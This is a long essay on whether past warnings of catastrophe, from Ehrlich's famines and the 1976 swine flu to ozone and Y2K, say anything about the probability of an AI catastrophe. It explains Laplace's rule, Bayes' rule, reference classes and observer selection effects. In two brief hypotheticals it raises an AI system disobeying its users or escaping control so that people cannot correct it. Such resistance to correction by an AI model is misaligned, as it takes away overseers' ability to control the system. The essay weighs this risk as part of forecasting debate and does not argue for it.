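Prices can rise when human welfare is improving and fall when it is getting worse. In the 2000s they rose because China was building cities and factories, and hundreds of millions of people were escaping poverty. Kirchner's index also shows prices below their 1980 level in 2020, when the pandemic hit. Ehrlich could have won the bet during one of the best periods in history for the world's poor. In a real collapse he might have had to pay Simon, because demand for copper would fall as factories closed.

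## What happened after past warnings of catastrophe

Ehrlich's famine forecast failed, but we can't judge all warnings of catastrophe by one case. The table sorts warnings into four classes.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The disaster would not have come even if nobody had acted | An infinite population in 2026 |
| Averted | The danger was real, and people removed its cause | Ozone depletion |
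| Fulfilled | The disaster came, roughly as described | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| Unresolved | The danger remains, and any deadline is still ahead | Nuclear war |

One warning can contain claims that belong in different classes, such as a date that has passed and a danger that remains.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They thought technology would keep people fed, but that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

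In ordinary exponential growth, a population takes the same time to double however large it is. Von Foerster assumed that people in a larger population can cooperate better against hardship, so that growth speeds up as numbers rise. He fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, covering nearly 2,000 years:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the population and *t* is the year. On this curve, the population doubles each time about half of the remaining years pass. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that 17, and the one after that 8, with infinitely many doublings fitting into the 67 years.

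| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

By mid-October 2026 the formula gives about 2 trillion people, and DeGeurin puts the real number at around 8.3 billion.

The forecast seemed accurate for more than thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. But the formula required the population to be growing by about 2.5% a year in 1987, and it was growing by about 1.8%, down from a peak of about 2.1% in the 1960s. Anyone who had compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen that the forecast was failing.

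Von Foerster wanted countries to halve their birth rates, and the world's birth rate has since roughly halved. That might seem to make this an averted catastrophe. Continued rapid growth was indeed a real possibility, and people's choices about family size slowed it. But the disaster he put a date on was impossible. In its last month the population would have had to grow from 2 trillion to infinity, and a pregnancy takes nine months. (He may not have meant the date very seriously, since he also proposed a population thermostat called a "peoplo-stat".)

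### A hole in the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out. The amount of CFCs in the air has since fallen. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

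Ozone depletion is about as clear a case of an averted catastrophe as we are likely to get. Scientists had measured the damage before most of the cuts in CFCs took effect, they understood the chemistry, and the damage stopped growing once the cause was under control. The size of the averted disaster has to be estimated with a model. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world that kept using CFCs and found that two thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065.

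### Was Y2K a false alarm?

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so that 2000 looked the same as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight on New Year's Eve, but very little went wrong. Programmers had been fixing the problem for years, a UN-backed centre had tracked each country's progress, and Russia and the United States had worked together to make sure that a glitch in an early-warning system didn't start a nuclear war.

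The Y2K fault was real. Programmers could test for it by setting a computer's clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999. Defenders of the repairs therefore count Y2K as a disaster that people averted.

Sceptics reply that countries that made little effort to repair their software also had little trouble. This evidence is relevant, but the comparison isn't fair. A country with few computers had less to repair, and one that computerised late may never have had the worst software. Many countries also used American and European programs that others had already fixed. A better comparison would count failures among similar repaired and unrepaired systems in one country.

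The Y2K repairs probably prevented a great many breakdowns. It is much less clear that they prevented the collapse of civilisation, because engineers could have fixed many of the failures as they appeared. Y2K may therefore have been both an averted problem and a false alarm about the end of the world.

### Two warnings about a pandemic

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. COVID-19 appeared within months. The World Health Organization later estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021.

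The panel was right about the kind of disaster, though the death toll it gave was several times too high for those two years. It deserves little credit for the timing, because it gave no date. Flu pandemics had already come in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a warning that another pandemic would eventually come was fairly safe. The warning could still have helped a government decide how many masks to store.

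American health officials gave a similar warning in 1976, with a very different result. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, with a strain of flu like the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. Officials had some good reasons for alarm. They believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before massive outbreaks began. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

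About 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine before the programme ended, and some died as a result. There was no epidemic, even among the 160 million who were not vaccinated, which is good evidence that the vaccine did not prevent one.

The two warnings were based on similar reasoning about a similar danger. A public health service with a low threshold for raising the alarm will sometimes vaccinate people against an epidemic that never comes.

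### Nuclear war and the limits to growth

In December 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that unless countries restricted nuclear weapons, some were certain to go off within ten years. None did in war. Snow could have argued that governments had partly met his condition, because by 1970 they had signed treaties against most nuclear tests and against the spread of the weapons. But the two largest arsenals held tens of thousands of warheads, so his certainty looks misplaced.

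The broader warning that there may one day be a nuclear war is unresolved. At least two countries have had the bomb since 1949, and the lack of a nuclear war since then is weak evidence about the risk, as were the shuttle's first 24 safe flights. The chance of getting this far without a nuclear war would be 93% if the yearly risk had been 0.1%, and still 46% if it had been 1%.

The Doomsday Clock also provides little evidence about whether people err toward optimism or pessimism. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses it to express how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself, and in 2026 they set it closer to midnight than ever, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. But the minutes and seconds don't stand for probabilities or dates, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

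*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is also unresolved, although people often cite it as a failure. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model that linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In its "standard run", which assumed no great change in how the world worked, growth continued until resources became so expensive to extract that too little money was left for investment. Industry then shrank, followed by food production and population, during the twenty-first century. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072. In other runs, people limited growth deliberately and avoided the collapse.

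*The Limits to Growth* included a table showing that if oil use kept growing exponentially, known reserves would last 20 years, and five times as much oil would last 50. Critics often say the book predicted that the world would run out of oil by the 1990s, but these figures were calculated from stated assumptions, and the authors didn't expect reserves to stay fixed.

The physicist Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data in 2008 and found that the world had followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that two other runs fit best, one that assumed more resources and ended in collapse, and one in which rapid technological progress prevented the worst of it. These findings are less alarming than they sound, because the runs look much alike until about 2020. Data from before then can show that the model described growth well, but they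 hardly test how it models collapse. Economists such as William Nordhaus made a more basic objection, similar to Simon's, that the models behind this work left too little room for people to respond to scarcity.

### When people react to the warning

Nordhaus's complaint is one case of a more general worry that forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avoid a catastrophe. Stefan Schubert's post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* calls this *sleepwalk bias*. Karl Marx, for example, thought the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. Schubert suggests that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it.

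He also thinks that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, taking into account how people are likely to respond, while a warning is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is a 90% chance that they will. The overall chance is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. An expert who says "60% unless we act" is right. If she or a journalist leaves out "unless we act", the warning becomes a prediction, and the figure is almost six times too high.

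People who warn of a catastrophe may even have a reason to leave out the condition "if nothing is done". Schubert points out that everyone expects some action, so a warning about what would happen without it may not frighten people enough. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more likely to make them act, but if they then prevent the disaster, the prediction turns out to be false.

But people do sometimes sleepwalk. Readers of the post offered the First World War, which diplomats had over a month to prevent, and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied this, and that such cases count against him only if observers had wrongly expected someone to step in. He later added that people are more likely to sleepwalk if:

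- the danger arrives too fast
- it is hard to observe
- voters have more pressing concerns
- countries are in conflict or would each rather leave the work to others
- the technical problem is harder than it seemed

By this list, ozone was a relatively easy case. Scientists could measure the damage, a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were available. Climate change is harder, partly because every country gains if the others cut their emissions first.

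Schubert's evidence is a handful of famous examples, and as one reader noted, only a representative sample of warnings could show whether the bias is common. The idea is plausible, but anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that people prevented it by heeding the warning.

We can test the claim that a disaster didn't happen because people acted on the warning. The most useful evidence comes from places where nobody acted, such as the 160 million Americans who didn't get the 1976 swine flu vaccine. When everyone acted, we can ask whether the damage had already begun, and whether the response was early and large enough to stop it. It also helps if the person who gave the warning said beforehand what would prevent the disaster. Molina and Rowland blamed CFCs for damaging the ozone layer, and the damage stopped growing after governments restricted CFCs. Ehrlich can't credit a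 remedy for preventing the disaster he predicted, because he had said that none would work in time.

### What happens when researchers count

A few researchers have tried to count cases rather than rely on anecdotes. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that didn't exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged examples, most of them from a small number of authors. Only four met their definition: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a maize disease that American officials wrongly expected to return in 1971.

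The researchers counted a case as a false positive only if it involved government action and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the danger was absent. They therefore didn't count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government had restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no such link, so the claim was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm. Because the criteria excluded cases like this, the researchers' findings don't show that 95% of supposed false alarms are genuine dangers.

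The researchers judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks and found the evidence still unclear in another third. If every unclear case turned out to be harmless, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to about 33. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that even the "real" group is doubtful, because the researchers included some risks without proof that they had harmed or could harm anyone. The study shows that critics of regulation have called many things false alarms too quickly, but it can't establish the share of warnings that are false, because the researchers started from a list of alleged false alarms rather than a list of warnings.

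In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020 without the catastrophe. That poor record should make us suspicious of anyone who names a year. But Rode and Fischbeck point out that we only observe apocalyptic forecasts when they fail. Someone who repeatedly predicts catastrophe within ten years can be wrong many times but right at most once, and there may then be no survivors to record it.

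Mainstream climate science has done much better, though with a different kind of claim. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. The researchers found some by searching for early papers that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide levels, and the rest were the main projections of the first three assessments by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four were too warm and three were too cool.

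A projection can also miss because it assumed the wrong emissions. Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming based on a 3-unit increase in the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, but the effect increases by only 2 units and the world warms by 0.6°C. The model still correctly projected 0.3°C of warming per unit. When Hausfather and colleagues compared these ratios, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Their test is fairly lenient because a projection passes if the uncertainty range around its error includes zero, and that range is wide over short periods.

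Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate the danger. They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for less dramatic ones, and call this "erring on the side of least drama".

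Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They accept that the studies they reviewed cover a small part of all climate projections, and one of these studies found that the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Later evidence is mixed too. Heise online's *Climate change* says that the IPCC's 1996 report projected a most likely sea-level rise of 8 cm over a period in which satellites measured 9 cm, although it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm. But Pielke (2025), in *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, says that RCP8.5, a scenario now widely seen as implausible, dominated research on the future climate for more than a decade. Scientists may have underestimated how fast ice melts and overestimated how much coal people will burn.

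The climate counts measure average warming and sea levels, which fall well short of a catastrophe. A scientist can correctly project the temperature in 2050 without knowing whether civilisation will cope with it.

### How to fill a list

Most people learn about past warnings from lists, whose compilers chose the entries because they already knew the outcomes. Daily Friend's *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021) takes two lists from Wikipedia, one of 190 forecasts of the apocalypse and another of 53 dates for the second coming of Christ, 48 of which had passed. Such lists favour confident forecasts, which are easier to find than careful ones. Rode and Fischbeck report that climate forecasts which mention uncertainty get less attention online, and that scientists mention it far more often than other people do. A compiler who searches the internet will therefore find a disproportionate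 number of forecasts by non-scientists.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a series mostly about dangers that officials ignored until people had suffered. Hansen and Tickner report that the editors of the first volume (2001) asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and got none they could use.

Defenders of doomsayers list social warnings that came true. For example, critics of the written word feared that people would stop training their memories, and few people today can recite long poems. But an opponent could use the same method to list warnings that failed, such as parents' fear that *Dungeons & Dragons* would turn their children into satanists. Many of these warnings were also about losing something people valued, which is far less severe than everyone dying.

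Some lists of foolish fears include catastrophes that hardly anybody feared. The investor Sarah Guo, explaining why she wasn't worried about AI, said that people had thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the shaking and speed of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers were frightened of overhead electric wires and demanded that companies bury them after one killed a repairman, John Feeks, in front of a crowd in 1889. Neither fear was about the end of the world, and the fear of electric wires was sensible, though the fear of trains was silly. Some people did think that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but physicists had examined the idea and rejected it.

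Lists of failed warnings also leave out failed reassurances. In May 2020 a White House economist used a curve to predict that American deaths from COVID-19 would end within ten days. The prediction was wrong by at least a million deaths, according to Current Affairs' *‘Climate Optimism’ Is Dangerous and Irrational* (2023). Few people collect such statements, partly because they are less memorable than warnings and partly because most reassurances are never written down.

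For a fair test, researchers would have to select cases without regard to how they turned out. They could take every warning and every reassurance about a large disaster from a few newspapers and scientific journals in, say, 1975, and have judges sort them by fixed rules. Even that sample would miss dangers nobody had thought of in 1975.

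## Do failed warnings lower the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Nobody has drawn such a sample, but many writers use lists of failed warnings to argue that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument goes like this:

1. Past warnings of catastrophe nearly all failed.
2. Warnings about AI are of the same kind.
3. So warnings about AI will probably fail too.

The argument from failed warnings became popular again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) treats *The Population Bomb*, global warming, and AI as scares that the American left used for political ends. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses the pandemic as the comparison, which is an odd choice because COVID-19 killed millions of people.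 But Lind's main claim, that existing laws can deal with AI with some changes, doesn't depend on earlier warnings having failed.

Other versions use older examples. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen traced the fear that our own inventions will destroy us to the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. In a public debate the same year, the AI scientist Yann LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once believed passengers couldn't breathe on a train going at 50 km/h.

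An essay in Palladium makes the most careful version of this argument. It dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when politicians and novelists expected new weapons to end civilisation. (In the 1860s some intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice.) Fears about nuclear war, overpopulation and the environment followed. Each time, according to the essay, people went from showing that a disaster was possible in principle to claiming that it was close, and the public lost interest after twenty or thirty years. The essay accepts that each prediction still has to be judged on its technical merits. It doesn't conclude that AI is safe, only that readers should insist on an argument with no missing steps. This conclusion is much weaker than the third line above and much easier to defend.

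The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* similarly suggests that doom is a mood of the times that moves from one threat to another, though it grants that AI and climate change differ enormously. It then names war as the threat that might deserve such a mood, so it evidently doesn't take the pattern to mean that every such fear is unwarranted.

People have also worried too little, for example about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Those who fear AI often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of atomic power in 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Examples of too much or too little worry show only that people sometimes make each mistake. To conclude more, we need to know how often they make each one.

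### Twenty failures in a row

Suppose a researcher had a fair sample of 20 past warnings, and all 20 had failed. It would be rash to conclude that the next has no chance of coming true. A standard way to avoid this is *Laplace's rule of succession*, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If *s* of *n* past warnings came true, the probability for the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

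With none out of 20, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The rule follows from treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before looking at the record. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, which matters when there are only 20 real cases. Someone who already believed that about one warning in 100 comes true, and gave that belief as much weight as 100 cases, would estimate 1/120, or 0.8%.

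A critic who applied Laplace's rule to 20 failed warnings would give the next one a 4.5% chance of being right, which is not reassuring when the warning is that everyone will die. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a group of superforecasters and other experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, about one-twelfth of the critic's figure.

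A longer record of failed warnings would lower the estimate. If all 190 apocalyptic forecasts on Wikipedia's list had failed, the rule would give 1/192, or 0.5%. But long lists tend to repeat the same worry, and ten failed predictions of one famine should count more like one failure than ten. If the 20 warnings covered only five separate dangers, the estimate would be 1/7, or 14%.

The estimate also depends on how the researcher scores each case. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more of the damage than anything else. In the war that followed, bombers burned much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and about 7% of Europe's population died. Palladium counts the warning as a failure because civilisation survived and because bullets and artillery did most of the killing. Someone who scored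 it as a warning of a devastating air war would count it as fulfilled, which would raise the estimate from 4.5% to 9.1%.

### What a warning adds

If we use Laplace's rule, we count a warning about AI as one more item on the list and ignore everything else we know about AI. With Bayes' rule, which we used for the two judges at the start, we can combine the warning with what we believed before we heard it.

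Suppose a certain kind of danger has a 1% chance of being real, and that experts raise the alarm about 90% of real dangers and 30% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 such dangers, 100 are real and 9,900 are harmless. The experts warn about 90 of the real ones and 2,970 of the harmless ones. The probability that a danger is real, given a warning, is therefore

90 / (90 + 2,970) = 2.9%

In this example, 97% of warnings fail, so a long list of failed warnings is easy to compile. Yet a warning still almost triples the probability of the danger.

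Learning about failed warnings should somewhat lower a reader's probability of catastrophe. Suppose she starts at 1% and thinks experts warn about 90% of real dangers and 10% of harmless ones. A warning then raises her probability to 8.3%. If a list of failures persuades her that experts warn about 30% of harmless dangers, her probability should fall to 2.9%. If it persuades her that they warn about 90% of harmless dangers, the warning is not evidence either way, and she should return to 1%. She should go below 1% only if she thinks experts are more likely to warn about a harmless danger than a real one.

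So a record of false alarms can cancel the worry that a warning adds, but it isn't normally a reason to worry less than if nobody had warned at all. The exception is if the failures are evidence about dangers, and not only about the people who warn of them. If some process, such as the search for substitutes that Simon described, usually removes dangers in time, then 1% was too high to begin with. But that argument depends on the process, so a critic would have to show that it also applies to AI.

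To estimate the numbers in the example, a researcher would need to count quite different things.

| Quantity | In the example | What a researcher would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a danger is real, before any warning | 1% | All suspected dangers, including those nobody warned about |
| Share of real dangers that bring a warning | 90% | All real dangers, including those that experts dismissed |
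| Share of harmless dangers that bring a warning | 30% | All harmless dangers, including those that experts examined and dropped |
| Share of warnings that are false | 97% | All warnings, including those that came true |

A list of failed warnings includes only the false alarms, not these totals, and the same number of false alarms can fit very different conclusions. Suppose the 2,970 false alarms came from 297,000 harmless cases instead of 9,900. Experts would then be warning about 1% of harmless cases, and they would be 90 times as likely to warn about a real danger as about a harmless case. If other evidence gave AI a 1% chance of being dangerous, a warning from these experts would raise that chance to 48%.

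A fair list of all warnings, true and false, would be much more useful. From it, a researcher could read off the share that came true without knowing any of the other quantities. (That share already takes the warning into account. Someone who got 4.5% from Laplace's rule, and then raised it because experts are warning about AI, would be counting the same warning twice.)

### What kind of warning is it?

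The argument's second premise is that warnings about AI are of the same kind as those that failed. A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which we take a base rate, and the estimated probability varies a lot with the class we choose. This table shows the estimates from Laplace's rule for four sets of warnings.

| Reference class | Came true | Estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for the second coming of Christ | 0 of 48 | 2% |
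| Dated predictions of climate catastrophe | 0 of 48 | 2% |
| Fears about fire, writing, printing, trains and computers | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| The pandemic warnings of 1976 and 2019 | 1 of 2 | 50% |

None of these classes is a random sample, and the small ones give high estimates mainly because Laplace's rule starts at 50%. Still, someone who wants a particular answer can find a class that gives it.

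In *The AI messiah*, the political scientist Ryan Briggs (2022) compares warnings about AI to religious prophecies. In his view, people who worry about AI claim that a godlike being is coming, possibly soon, and that we will live in paradise if we prepare for it and die if we don't. Because the many earlier claims of this form have all been wrong, he gives such arguments almost no weight. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse* also presents fears about AI alongside a list of predicted dates for the end of the world.

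The form of a claim seems a poor guide to its truth. In 1942 a physicist could have warned that a weapon of unheard-of power was coming, that he couldn't say when, and that humanity might not survive unless it prepared. How a forecaster reached a conclusion matters more. Calculating dates from scripture doesn't work, but its failure tells us little about a conclusion drawn from how companies build and train AI systems. Briggs later called one reply to his post underrated. The reply said that the danger from AI is real but strange, and that people describe it as they would a messiah because they have no better story.

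Writers often group predictions of catastrophe in ways that fit what they already believe. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* puts AI in the same class as Christian prophecy but leaves climate change out, and concludes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, should rank climate change above AI. Townhall and Palladium put climate change and AI in the same class and doubt both.

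Forecasts of famine and exhausted resources are more like warnings about AI than prophecies are, because the forecasters reasoned from evidence about the world. Many of these forecasts failed because scarcity gives people time and a motive to adapt. People may adapt to the risks of AI too. A system that disobeys its users is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI controllable. But scarcity gets worse gradually, and a farmer who plants the wrong crop can plant another next year. If an AI system escaped control and could stop people from correcting it, they might not get a second attempt.

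LeCun and Andreessen judge AI by the record of new technologies, but their examples are technologies that we still use, largely because they turned out to be safe enough. They leave out passenger airships and leaded petrol, which an opponent could use to argue just as well that AI will prove dangerous. The safe technologies also became safe through accidents. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to fit firewalls and extinguishers. That history is encouraging if AI's early accidents are small enough to learn from, but much less so if the first serious one is fatal.

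Some of the people warning about AI helped to build it, which might be a reason to trust them more. Besides Coxon and Hubinger, they include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assume such people know best, even though the industry benefits from the idea that its products are awesomely powerful.

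People who build a technology have a mixed record of judging its dangers in the cases described so far. NASA's engineers were roughly right about the shuttle, and programmers were right about the Y2K fault. But Szilard spread the idea in 1950 that cobalt bombs could poison the whole planet, and Palladium points out that weather scatters fallout too unevenly for that. Three cases are too few to establish how often builders are right. The shuttle engineers could also learn from a long history of rocket failures, while people building AI have no comparable history to learn from about extinction.

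The narrowest reference class would be past forecasts by the people who now warn about AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says these forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". Much of Mock's complaint is that the forecasters failed to foresee how politicians would behave, a mistake someone can make without overestimating the technology.

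### If no class fits

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough to run a business. A country leaving the eurozone would be a more unusual event, but a forecaster can compare it to other failed negotiations or abandoned treaties. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

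We can sometimes do without a reference class if we have a good theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. No such model exists for AI, so forecasters rely on judgment, and their estimates differ widely. The Irish Times reports that one group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to justify if the forecasts contain little information about the risk.

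One possible justification is that superforecasters have done well on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success on ordinary questions can't show who is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. She might call a one-in-a-million risk 1%, exaggerating it ten thousandfold. But this affects only about one answer in 100, and barely worsens her score each time. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart with one common scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

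Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough for the first scoring method. Researchers could therefore find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general. They would still face the reference class problem, because they would have to assume that someone who judges rare storms and bankruptcies well also judges extinction well.

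If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the argument from failed warnings is as weak as the estimates it attacks, because it also applies a base rate from past cases to AI. A critic can't consistently reject Hubinger's 10% estimate because AI is unprecedented and then cite the famines Ehrlich wrongly predicted to lower the estimate to 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons other than failed warnings why experts might overestimate the risk. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out the opposite reasons, which they find less persuasive, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. This is a reasonable view about who has the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the probability is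 low. One reader made a similar point about their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they say estimates are no more rigorous than they were two years earlier.

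Without a reference class for AI catastrophe, the prior depends on the steps of the argument for danger, and there is no reason to set it at zero or 50% by default. These steps include whether companies can build systems more capable than people, whether those systems would pursue harmful goals, and whether anyone could stop them. Some of these steps have reference classes of their own. For example, researchers can count how often companies release products with known faults, or how often intruders get past computer security.

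### Would anyone be left to notice?

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post replying to Briggs, relies on the point, also made by Rode and Fischbeck, that a correct prediction of extinction might leave no survivors to record it. We would therefore see only failed predictions of extinction, however dangerous the world was.

This is an *observer selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only survivors are there to examine the record. The post relies on a paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, which works out the size of the effect in a simple case. Let *P* be the probability of some disaster in a past period, such as a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten the species, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity survives it. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with the disaster in their past is

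*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*). Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, though the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If nobody can survive the disaster, no inhabited planet will have a record of one.

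The arithmetic is sound, but it isn't clear that it should change anyone's estimate. In the comments on the blog post, Toby Crisford describes someone who tosses a biased coin hundreds of times and owns a blue tile. If the coin ever lands heads, there is some chance that she must paint the tile red. On average, people whose tiles stay blue will have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias implies. But someone who has recorded every toss should estimate the bias from the tosses, because the colour of her tile gives her no further information. Crisford argues that our existence likewise tells us nothing more once we know which disasters happened. The post's author replies that people with red tiles can still look at them, whereas the dead observe nothing. Crisford agrees that this is a difference but can't see why it should lead to a different estimate. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas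 2024) also rejects the claim that the historical record is biased in this way.

Even if the critics are wrong, the effect is limited, because our survival doesn't make extinction more likely than we thought at the start. Suppose we first think our world is equally likely to be safe, with no chance of extinction so far, or dangerous, with a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 worlds of each kind, all the safe ones and 500 of the dangerous ones survive. If survival counts as evidence, the chance that we live in a dangerous world falls from 50% to 33%, because 500 of the 1,500 surviving worlds are dangerous. If it doesn't count, because we could never have observed anything else, the chance stays at 50%.

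The effect also has less to do with AI than the blog post implies. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, and say the effect applies to those that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate largely from the Earth's own record. Nobody estimates the danger of superintelligent AI from a record like that. The effect matters here only when a critic uses failed predictions of total extinction as evidence.

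Most failed warnings were about disasters smaller than human extinction. If 200 million people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, about 95% of people would have been left alive. Humanity would certainly have survived the famine, so *Q* is 100% and the formula gives exactly *P*, with no bias. His failed forecast therefore counts fully against him, and a failed prediction of drowned cities or of a nuclear war that kills a hundred million people counts fully against whoever made it. The same applies to warnings that AI will cause mass unemployment or a worldwide failure of the internet by some date, since almost everyone would survive either event.

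## Which way forecasts about AI have erred so far

Some forecasts that gave dates for AI developments can now be checked. Most are about what AI systems will be able to do and when, and only a few are about harm. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose someone predicted in 2022 that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and would then put mathematicians out of work. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so she was right about the capability, but her date was five years too late. Neither result shows whether she was right about mathematicians losing their jobs.

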